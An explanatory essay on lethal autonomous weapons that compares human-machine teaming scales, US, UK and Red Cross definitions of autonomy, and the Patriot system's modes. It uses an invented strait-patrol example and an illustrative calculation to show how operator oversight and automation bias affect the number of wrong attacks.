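# Human-machine teaming levels and the encoding of commander's intent in lethal autonomous weapons

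## Commander's intent, the rules on force and autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention by an operator. Militaries are interested in such weapons partly because radio links can fail or be jammed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, states that they are expected to be used where communications are poor or absent. Without a link, no one can supervise the weapon, so its commander's intent and the legal limits on its actions must be encoded before it sets out.

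Armies have long faced a similar problem with human soldiers. A unit that loses contact with headquarters has to act on what its commander said beforehand, so officers learn to write a statement of the commander's intent for that situation.

### Commander's intent and mission command

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the end state the commander wants. It guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a company of soldiers has to hold a river bridge while the rest of its brigade withdraws. The purpose is to let the brigade get away. The key tasks, which this purpose requires whatever else changes, are to deny the enemy a crossing and keep the road behind the bridge open. In the end state, the brigade is clear, the enemy is still on the far bank and the company is on its way to rejoin the others.

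US Army doctrine uses these parts, but Marines divide the statement a little differently. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* emphasizes purpose, the "why" of a mission, because it endures while the tasks may change. A commander may later add a method and an end state as the situation becomes clearer. Intent also has a wider audience than most of what a headquarters produces. Planning guidance is for the planners, while intent is also for the people who carry out the plan.

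Commander's intent is part of mission command, a style of command in which the commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to choose the means. Its opposite is the detailed order, which prescribes the means too. Suppose enemy engineers start to build a floating bridge two miles upstream from the company. Under a detailed order, the company's post is the old bridge, and its captain needs permission to leave it. Under mission command, the captain can send half the company upstream at once, since an enemy crossing anywhere would defeat the purpose. The advantage of detailed orders is that neighbouring units and the artillery know where everyone is. Mission command gives up some of that predictability in exchange for speed and better use of what people on the spot can see.

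The US Army's 2012 doctrine described mission command as the use of orders that enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent", on the ground that military operations defy orderly and precise control. The Army's *Mission Command* (2019) replaced that text. During the revision, *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, an Army article on the general in charge of its training and doctrine, listed the new version's seven principles. They include competence, trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative, mission orders and the commander's intent. Most of the seven concern the people who give and receive the order, and a commander can write down and hand over only the mission orders and the intent.

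A few sentences are enough between people partly because officers who have trained together share a great deal that nobody needs to spell out. The captain at the bridge knows that "keep the road open" does not mean firing on refugees who block it. Subordinates can also ask questions, and armies commonly have them repeat the intent in their own words before an operation so that misunderstandings can be corrected in time. Soldiers can also refuse orders. They have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful ones, and some go further than the law demands. The international relations scholar Enemark points out in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, which was given as evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, that soldiers have at times disobeyed orders for the sake of a greater good, and at other times spared an enemy whom the rules allowed them to kill.

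Trust and shared understanding take work even among people. The general in the Army's article, Stephen Townsend, conceded that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", and the Army's senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training that had left junior leaders little room to lead. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* lists a discussion of how to train subordinates for mission command among the revision's main changes. A weapon has none of this background when someone switches it on, so machine-readable forms of intent have to state much that an officer would leave unsaid.

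### Rules of engagement and the law of war

Intent concerns what a commander wants to achieve. Separate rules limit the force that anyone may use to achieve it.

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. Governments and senior commanders issue them for political and military reasons as well as legal ones, so they may be stricter than the law, though they cannot permit what the law forbids. In a war at sea, for instance, the law generally allows a warship to attack an enemy warship on sight, but a government that fears escalation may order its captains to hold fire until the other ship comes within a set distance or shows that it is about to attack. Such rules can change from week to week.

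The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how parties to an armed conflict may use force. Three of its duties matter most for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. In practice, it is often hard to tell which is which. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouched beside a road in a war zone, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier has to infer the child's purpose from behaviour and surroundings, because the outline alone is not enough. People also get identification wrong. Ramos led a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. The fire struck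 the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. This was an error about friend and foe, but the same kind of mistake can kill civilians.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack when the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A single army lorry is a lawful target, but if it stands against a crowded block of flats and only a large bomb is available, the attack is very likely unlawful. The law sets no numerical ratio, so someone has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage in each case.

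Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An air force that plans to destroy a bridge might wait until night, when the market traffic has gone. The duty continues after the decision to attack, so if a bus drives onto the bridge as the aircraft approaches, the crew has to reconsider.

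The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims above all to reduce "unintended engagements". The term means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. An attack can therefore be lawful and within the rules of engagement but still count as a failure because the commander did not want it.

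### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, although diplomats have been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, with no further action by an operator. This includes a weapon that an operator can watch and override, if it can also act without them. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. These categories roughly match the common shorthand of a person in, on or out of the loop. The US classification depends on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how technically sophisticated the weapon is.

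A weapon's classification depends heavily on what counts as a "specific group" of targets. Under the directive, a particular flotilla of enemy vessels qualifies, but a general class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of a mission that becomes hard to classify partway through. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose. The article also points out that classification depends on how a weapon is used as well as what it can do. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its users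 have required an operator to approve each attack, which makes it semi-autonomous in practice.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, adopted a definition in 2021 that is close to the American one. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The committee adds that the weapon reacts to what its sensors detect, comparing it with a general target profile, so the person who activates the weapon does not choose the specific target and may not know where or when it will strike.

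The United Kingdom has used a much stricter definition of autonomy, quoted by Enemark, in which an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. This comes close to describing a good subordinate under mission command.

Whether the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, counts as autonomous depends on the definition. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over a large area after activation until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It needs no link to an operator, though its design confines it to a set time and area. Just Security observes that the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because people choose the area and the kind of target but the munition finds the particular radar.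 It does not meet the British definition, because it responds to a signal without understanding why a commander would want the radar destroyed. According to Enemark, it also appears to have no means of switching itself off if people unexpectedly come near the radar.

A government that applies the strict test could therefore own weapons like the Harpy and still truthfully deny having autonomous weapons. Enemark suspects that the UK Ministry of Defence had this test in mind when it said it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. He recommends that the UK move towards the American and Red Cross definitions. The British wording probably reflects a past position. In December 2023 the House of Lords committee that had taken Enemark's evidence expressed surprise that the government had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon, and urged it to adopt one.

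The American definition may soon change too. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update its directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text had come to public notice by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use. Some analysts want the update to cover more than the weapon itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which assigns targets to many drones at once should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right, because the decision to strike will increasingly lie in that software.

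Specialists who follow the same war can disagree about whether such weapons are in use. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded a truly autonomous weapon, and that the V2U comes closest. Part of the disagreement seems to be over what counts as autonomy. CSIS means a machine that receives a goal and works out the route, target and method itself, which is closer to the British test than to the American one.

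The American and Red Cross definitions are more useful for the problem of conveying intent, because the British wording presupposes a machine that already understands what its commander means, which a commander cannot take for granted.

### The strait mission

Consider an invented case. A navy wants to bring a convoy of supply ships through a narrow strait, which small armed boats have been using to attack shipping. It sends an armed, uncrewed boat ahead of the convoy. The commander's order is as follows:

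> Keep armed attack boats out of the strait for six hours so that the convoy can pass safely. Patrol the strait and stop any attack boat that tries to enter, by force if necessary. Do not harm the fishing boats or the hospital ship. At the end of the six hours the convoy is to be clear of the strait and all other traffic unharmed.

The order contains a purpose, key tasks and an end state. Its third sentence is a constraint, a condition the boat's actions must meet no matter what they would gain.

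Four kinds of vessel share the water with the uncrewed boat. The convoy's ships are large and keep to a known route. The attack boats are small and fast. The fishing boats are about the same size as the attack boats, follow no timetable and sometimes cross the strait at speed. They are civilian vessels, and nobody may attack them while they go about their ordinary work. The hospital ship is easy to recognise by its white hull and red crosses, and the Geneva Conventions give it special protection.

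Ramos, who opposes handing lethal decisions to machines in close combat on land, accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. The strait, however, is heavily cluttered. Distinction here means telling an attack boat from a fishing boat of similar size. Proportionality matters when an attack boat passes close to the hospital ship, and precautions might include a loudspeaker warning or a second look from another angle.

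The radio link works in harbour but not during the six-hour mission, so nobody can approve, watch or call off an attack. The boat cannot report what it finds or request guidance, and nobody can change its orders if the convoy is late or turns back. It is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, because the commander has named a class of target, "armed attack boats", and left the boat to find members of that class. With the same hull and gun, it would be semi-autonomous if the commander had chosen a particular flotilla before launch and the boat had been built to attack only those vessels.

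## Levels of human interaction with a weapon

With a working radio link, an operator ashore could steer the navy's uncrewed boat and fire its gun, approve targets that its software proposes, or watch and intervene only to stop an attack. Human-machine teaming is the general term for dividing a task between people and machines. Engineers and defence officials have drawn up several scales to describe this division, and they do not all measure the same thing.

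### The main scales

The best-known scale has three levels, based on how much control a person has over an attack once the weapon is running. With a person in the loop, an autonomous boat sends the operator a picture of a suspected attack boat and holds its fire until the operator approves. With a person on the loop, it fires unless the operator stops it in time. With the person out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack after the boat is activated.

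Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, published a finer scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels also cover how many options the computer offers and how much it reports afterwards. In simplified form they are:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help from the computer. |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options. |
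| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked. |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person. |
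| 10 | The computer does everything and ignores the person. |

Levels 2 to 5 all keep a person in the loop, but that person's work varies greatly. At level 2, the boat's operator might have to compare all twelve vessels in the area, while at level 5 the operator sees the one vessel that the software recommends attacking and may never look at the other eleven. From level 7 upwards, nobody can stop a given attack, and the levels differ only in what people learn about it. This information still matters on a long mission, because an operator who hears of one mistaken attack may be able to prevent the next.

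In 2000, Sheridan and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mainly describe deciding and acting, although a machine can also take over the work that comes before a decision. Their model splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gives each stage its own level of automation. On the strait boat, the stages would be sweeping the water with radar and cameras, classifying a contact as a fishing boat or an attack boat, choosing whether to warn, wait or fire, and aiming the gun. A designer could fully automate the sweep and the aiming and still leave the choice to a person.

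Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, wants roughly this arrangement for ground combat. He thinks software that combined his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake in Afghanistan, but he would leave the decision to fire to the leader. In terms of the four-stage model, he accepts a high level of automation in acquiring and analysing information and a low level in choosing the action.

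The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons defines three classes. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets, but the weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, time the shot and home in by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but is designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. The third class covers other autonomous weapons, which need not let operators intervene in this way.

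Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The match does not hold for a "fire and forget" missile, which follows its target without further guidance from the person who launched it. That person may be unable to recall the missile, and so is out of the loop in the ordinary sense after launch. The directive still classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

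### One missile-defence system in two modes

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows how the scales apply to a real weapon. In semi-automatic mode, it needs the crew's approval before launching an interceptor. In automatic mode, according to Breaking Defense, it fires on incoming threats unless a person overrides it. Engineers call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception, respectively, terms used in course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

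A crew can change the mode without touching the radar, the launchers or the missiles. The change moves Patriot on every scale:

| Scale | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| The loop | Person in the loop | Person on the loop |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5, approval | Level 6, limited time to veto |
| Four stages | Machine does most of the sensing, analysis and guidance; crew makes the choice | Machine also makes the choice, subject to a veto |
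| US directive | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous |

The psychologist John Hawley, in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS, treats the change from semi-automatic to automatic mode as a sharp break, though it looks like a small step on the ten-level scale. An engineer at one of the main contractors told him that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a ballistic missile defence that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley's view is more convincing, because the change reverses what happens when the crew does nothing. If the crew is too distracted or uncertain to act, the system does not launch in semi-automatic mode but can launch in automatic mode.

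Level 6 also assumes that the crew can use its veto. If Patriot launches an interceptor before anyone understands what the screen shows, it is in practice working at level 7, where the system acts and people find out afterwards.

Under the directive, a weapon with any mode intended for autonomous operation does not qualify for the approval route open to purely semi-autonomous weapons, even if its crews normally approve every shot.

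### What a single label leaves out

Two crews can both be "on the loop" even if one has ten seconds to stop an attack and the other has ten minutes. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides give flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four minutes for its Al Samoud. A Patriot crew has only part of that time to decide, because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it. At sea, an attack boat moving at 40 knots covers a nautical mile in 90 seconds, so an operator who first sees it three nautical miles from the convoy has at most four and a half minutes. The directive's wording on supervision implies a time limit, since a system that can be stopped only after the damage is done would not meet the definition.

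What the operator can see matters as much. Suppose the boat sends only a red symbol marked "attack boat". The operator can approve or refuse, but cannot check the classification. Live video that shows nets on the deck would make approval a real check. The Department of Defense wants interfaces that help operators make informed decisions about targets, but its specific requirements, such as feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, concern the weapon more than the evidence on a target.

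Most labels also assume one person and one weapon. In Ukraine, striking a target with a single small drone typically takes three to six people, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS. Software that coordinates hundreds or thousands of drones is meant to reverse that ratio, and Anduril already advertises teams of systems under one operator. If one person approves attacks for thirty boats and each boat sends a request every ten minutes, the operator has 20 seconds for each decision, with no breaks. The operator is still in the loop, at level 5, but has become a bottleneck and has a strong incentive to approve each request.

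Finally, an operator with the formal power to refuse may have little of that power in practice. Patriot missiles shot down allied aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance after the war and found that the operators "were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. Those crews could override the machine, but their training discouraged them from doing so. Hawley describes the range between manual control and full, reliable automation as a "dangerous middle ground".

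A commander planning to use a supervised boat would therefore find "on the loop" less useful than a description such as "one operator for four boats, live video, about two minutes to stop an attack, and authority to refuse without asking a superior".

### Where the loop begins

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) objects to the loop labels on other grounds. He argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and the service's former chief AI ethics officer, who says the loop framework "muddles more than it clarifies". Chapa says that whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop.

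They have a point, because the ordinary labels cover only what happens from activation onward, and much of the human judgement in an attack comes earlier. A commander who spends a day studying shipping patterns before sending out an autonomous boat may exercise more judgement than an operator who approves thirty red symbols in ten minutes. None of the scales above accounts for that day of study. Deveraux wants the department to concentrate on who may authorise such a weapon, what training they need, what restrictions apply and who is accountable for mistakes.

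But "always in the loop" can replace the labels only if it distinguishes between very different weapons, such as a guided missile and an armed boat on a week-long patrol. A captain sees an enemy warship, selects it and launches a missile that arrives one minute later. A nearby fishing boat at 10 knots can move about 300 metres in that time, so what the captain saw is still a good guide to what the missile will meet. The patrol boat's commander names a class of target and an area, and the patrol boat may attack something six days later. At 10 knots, a fishing boat could travel 1,680 nautical miles in a week. What the commander knew about the traffic is therefore of very little use by the time of the attack, and the commander never saw the vessel that the patrol boat attacks.

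Both commanders are in the loop on Deveraux's account, because both chose the weapon, the place and the time, so the phrase doesn't distinguish them. They differ in how old and how specific the last human decision was, and in how many attacks it allowed. The strait mission falls between the two. Its orders are up to six hours old when the boat fires, and other vessels travelling at 10 knots can cover 60 nautical miles in six hours.

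Britain's Brimstone missile is a harder case. In one of its modes, the operator marks out an area and the missile searches it for a target. The operator has good reason to believe the area contains a valid target, since the missile cannot loiter and would otherwise be wasted, but the missile selects the particular vehicle. An early version worked only in this mode, which the Royal Air Force found incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 it requested an urgent modification so that a person could select the target with a laser, even though people had also designed, aimed and launched the early version.

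Deveraux's proposals are better than the slogan. He suggests limits on the types of target and on the situations in which units may use autonomous weapons, and a checklist that makes planners set restrictions for each mission. A good checklist would make planners account for the difference between a minute and a week. His objection holds against anyone who judges human control only by the last moments of a strike, but it is still worth asking what people can do in those moments.

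Deveraux also differs from the directive in treating rapid defence against incoming missiles as human-machine teaming rather than the use of an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense counts a system that selects and attacks missiles under supervision as autonomous, although it exempts many such defences from its most demanding approval process.

The meaning of "in the loop" varies, which has already caused confusion in Washington. A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is compatible with a weapon that selects its own targets. It has no rule that an operator must be in the loop. The official's statement is true of every weapon if the loop includes design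 and planning, but wrong if the loop begins at activation.

Officers have made the same mistake. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen complained that a colonel working on counter-drone defences believed the policy required a person to authorise each engagement. According to Allen, the policy permitted the kind of autonomy the colonel thought it forbade and exempted it from senior review.

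### The 2026 dispute over definitions

In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive, which reopened the question of what its classes should cover. A dispute that February between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, had already made the terms more widely known.

Tan thinks the definitions need tightening but not replacing. His main concern is weapons that can act autonomously but that militaries field as semi-autonomous by policy, such as Anduril's Altius drone. The company has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", although its chief executive indicated in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The drone's classification therefore depends on whether one considers its abilities, its marketing or its use.

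Classifying weapons by how their owners use them is reasonable, but the class is hard to verify. A government can quickly drop a policy of requiring human approval, and an outsider who inspects the drone may see no difference. For example, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator carries out its strike missions. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this, and inspecting the hardware alone could not settle the matter.

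Bondar and Mande accept the directive's test of selecting and engaging targets, but object that people still apply it only to the drone or missile. Their definition would cover any "agent" that meets the test, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one.

The strait mission illustrates this concern. Suppose the navy sends ten boats with a working link, and a program in the harbour assigns each one a target. Each boat attacks only the vessel assigned to it, so each looks semi-autonomous. But no person selected the targets, and the directive defines an operator as a person, so the program and the boats together are an autonomous weapon by the directive's own test. An official could still argue that the program is not itself a weapon and so falls outside the directive, which excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The proposal would close that gap.

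Bondar and Mande would also go beyond their own definition and include any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction. Taken literally, this includes a program that only merges radar tracks for a human officer, since a bad track can lead to a death. The narrower wording, which requires a system to select and engage targets, covers the harbour program without classifying many of a headquarters' computers as weapons.

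The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Tan also expects that autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected systems and that definitions centred on a single weapon will become harder to apply. He adds a more practical reason for precision, which is that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

### Matching control to the weapon and its use

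The US standard of "appropriate" human judgement deliberately sets no fixed level. According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Few people would disagree, since a system that shoots down shells over a desert base hardly needs the same supervision as one that hunts for people in a city. It is harder to settle who decides the level and which level applies if nobody has decided.

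Daniele Amoroso, a scholar of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, have proposed an answer. They use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
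5. A program selects and attacks targets to meet goals set earlier, with no further human involvement.

Patriot moves from level 3 to level 4 when its crew switches it to automatic mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 for every weapon by default. States could agree on exceptions through if-then rules that set out which level of control is enough, given what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

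For example, they think level 4 might be acceptable for systems that only defend against objects such as incoming shells and missiles. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on a known target, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm is harder to predict, so it tends to need something closer to level 1 or 2. They rule out level 5 unless the time and area are so tightly limited that the choice of target can still be traced to a person.

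Their reasons are that a person must be able to catch failures that built-in safeguards miss, that someone must be legally answerable if an attack is a crime, and that a decision to kill should come from a moral agent, which a machine is not. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers do and still fail the last two conditions.

They also reject the idea, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that control at the planning stage is enough. This is close to Deveraux's position. They accept that planning-stage control may work for targets whose location commanders know in advance, but not for targets a weapon comes across on the way, because the conditions that justified launching it can change before it attacks.

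The strait mission's targets are crewed boats that nobody has identified in advance, civilians share the water, and the weapon spends six hours looking for something to attack. Under this scheme, each of these is a reason for more human control, but without a radio link the weapon can operate only at level 5.

Militaries that want autonomous weapons for these conditions will find the default hard to accept, and the United States and other powers have resisted a binding international rule. The scheme also depends on states agreeing about each exception, and they have not agreed even on the definition of an autonomous weapon. Still, the navy's planners would have a definite answer, which they cannot get from a standard of "appropriate" judgement. They could send the boat ahead to watch the strait and broadcast warnings, but before it could fire they would need to restore the link or put a person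 close enough to choose the target.

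## How the level of human interaction changes unforeseen effects

If the navy restored the link to its boat, a person ashore could refuse a bad attack or stop the boat after the first one. The software would be no better at telling fishing boats from attack boats, but the person could limit how far an error spreads. How much they could limit it would depend on the weapon's rate of fire and ammunition as well as on the person's attention.

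### How one fault becomes many wrong attacks

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides the risk of an autonomous system into the likelihood that it fails and the damage it could do before a person corrects it, which Scharre calls damage potential. A weapon's damage potential grows with its warhead size, rate of fire, ammunition supply, the area within its reach and the time before anyone can intervene.

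Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons to show why time and area matter. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator knows or suspects is there. The Harpy loitering munition can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same flaw made both weapons mistake an airport's radar for an air-defence radar, HARM would hit the airport only if it lay in the missile's narrow field of view during those few minutes, while the Harpy would have hours to find it. Still, each weapon can destroy only one target, and people can stop launching more when they learn of the mistake.

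A reusable drone with several missiles would remove that limit. If it searched for radars and attacked them by itself, the same flaw could lead it to strike wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person approved each strike, the drone could still hit a wrong target, but the operator could refuse the next strike. The operator of a HARM can also consider whether a particular radar is next to a block of flats, whereas someone who sends out an autonomous drone can only judge the likely effects of attacking radars across the whole area.

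Identical weapons also share their faults. According to Scharre, eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, because of a fault that testing had missed. Eight pilots would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, and Scharre argues that this variety among people protects armies against mass failure. He is largely right, but armies deliberately reduce the variety through common training, as with the Patriot crews of 2003, who had all learned to trust the same software.

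Better engineering makes faults rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing has reduced errors in some software to 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, and although most may be harmless, nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real weapon. An armed boat carries 20 munitions and fires twice a minute. Partway through its patrol, a systematic fault makes it classify every fishing boat as an attack boat, and every attack it makes from then on is wrong.

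If a supervisor stops the boat within 30 seconds, before it can fire again, the boat makes one wrong attack. If the supervisor takes two minutes, it makes four. If nobody can stop it, it makes 20 and runs out of munitions nine and a half minutes after the first.

When a person has to approve each shot, the number of wrong attacks depends on how well that person checks. Suppose the approver catches each wrong proposal with probability *c* and switches the weapon off at the first catch. The chance that at least one wrong attack gets through is 1 − *c*, the chance of at least two is (1 − *c*)², and so on. These chances add up to the expected number of wrong attacks before the first catch, (1 − *c*)/*c*.

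| Human role | Performance | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Catches 70% of errors | 0.43 |
| In the loop | Catches 50% of errors | 1 |
| In the loop | Catches 20% of errors | 4 |
| On the loop | Stops the boat within 30 seconds | 1 |
| On the loop | Stops the boat within two minutes | 4 |
| Out of the loop | Cannot stop the boat | 20 |

An inattentive approver can therefore be worse than an alert supervisor, even though the approver has more formal control. With these numbers, approval works better than a 30-second veto only if the approver catches more than half of the errors.

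The calculation assumes that there are always more vessels to attack, that the stop command works and that approval does not slow the boat's fire. The formula also ignores the limit of 20 munitions, but including it lowers the result for *c* = 0.2 only from 4 to 3.95.

The assumption that each check is independent of the last is more doubtful. An operator who has just approved a fishing boat as an attack boat may well approve the next one for the same reason. In the extreme case, one operator in five catches the fault at once and the other four never catch it. The average catch rate is still 20%, but the expected number of wrong attacks is now 16. Four times out of five, the armed boat fires all its munitions, so approval protects the fishing boats little better than no human control.

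A fault shared by several boats multiplies the damage. If ten boats start firing at the same moment, a single command that halts them all within 30 seconds limits the total to ten wrong attacks. If the supervisor has to stop them one at a time, taking 30 seconds for each, the total is 55. Without any way to stop them, it is 200.

An autonomous weapon could still be safer if it failed much less often. The boat that nobody can stop would need to have systematic faults about 47 times less often to match the boat whose approver catches 70% of errors, but only five times less often to match the one whose approver catches 20%. The comparison leaves out isolated errors and mistakes that people introduce.

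### Why people miss errors

Watching for rare events is hard. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, a task meant to resemble radar watch. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. The strait mission lasts six hours, and on a quiet day its supervisor would have nothing to do.

People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. The boat's operator might therefore approve an attack on a fishing boat because the screen labels it an attack boat, or overlook a real attack boat because the software raised no alarm.

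Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites evidence that this tendency increases under pressure and stress, which are normal in war. She argues that a person placed at the end of an automated process may give only the appearance of control. She also criticises the common advice to give machines and people the tasks each does best. Handing a task to a machine changes the work that remains and often leaves the person monitoring the machine, which people do badly.

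Too little trust also causes problems. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats over-trust and under-trust as related risks, both of which AI can make worse. An operator who has seen the boat raise ten false alarms may dismiss an eleventh that is real, allowing an attack boat to reach the convoy. One remedy is a display that explains how the software reached its conclusion, but Puscas warns that such displays add complexity and can weaken the control they are meant to support. An operator with 20 seconds to decide also has little time to read an explanation.

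In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As a machine took over more of a task, people generally performed better while it worked, but they performed worse when it failed. They also had a poorer grasp of the situation. The results suggest that these losses are most likely once a machine goes beyond analysing information and begins to select actions.

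This is a reason to have the strait boat's software label vessels without recommending which to attack. The operator would then have to form a judgement and would be better prepared for a fault, but performance would be slower or poorer on the many occasions when nothing is wrong. The experiments studied conventional automation in simulated tasks, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size among crews who use current AI systems.

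In a later study, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to find out who is most likely to over-rely on AI. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. Some were told the advice came from an AI system, others that it came from a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew more.

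The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the study cannot be used to estimate *c* for a trained crew. Still, if soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could teach them enough to trust a system but not enough to know when to doubt it.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Operators also need to understand what is going wrong. Scharre draws here on sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means one failure sets off the next before people have time to react. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems may be rare but are inevitable in the long run.

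His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal led two cooling pumps to shut down. Someone had left a valve closed in the emergency cooling system, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. They had the authority to intervene throughout, but did not know what to correct. In the illustrative calculation, the supervisor would also have to make this kind of diagnosis within the 30 seconds.

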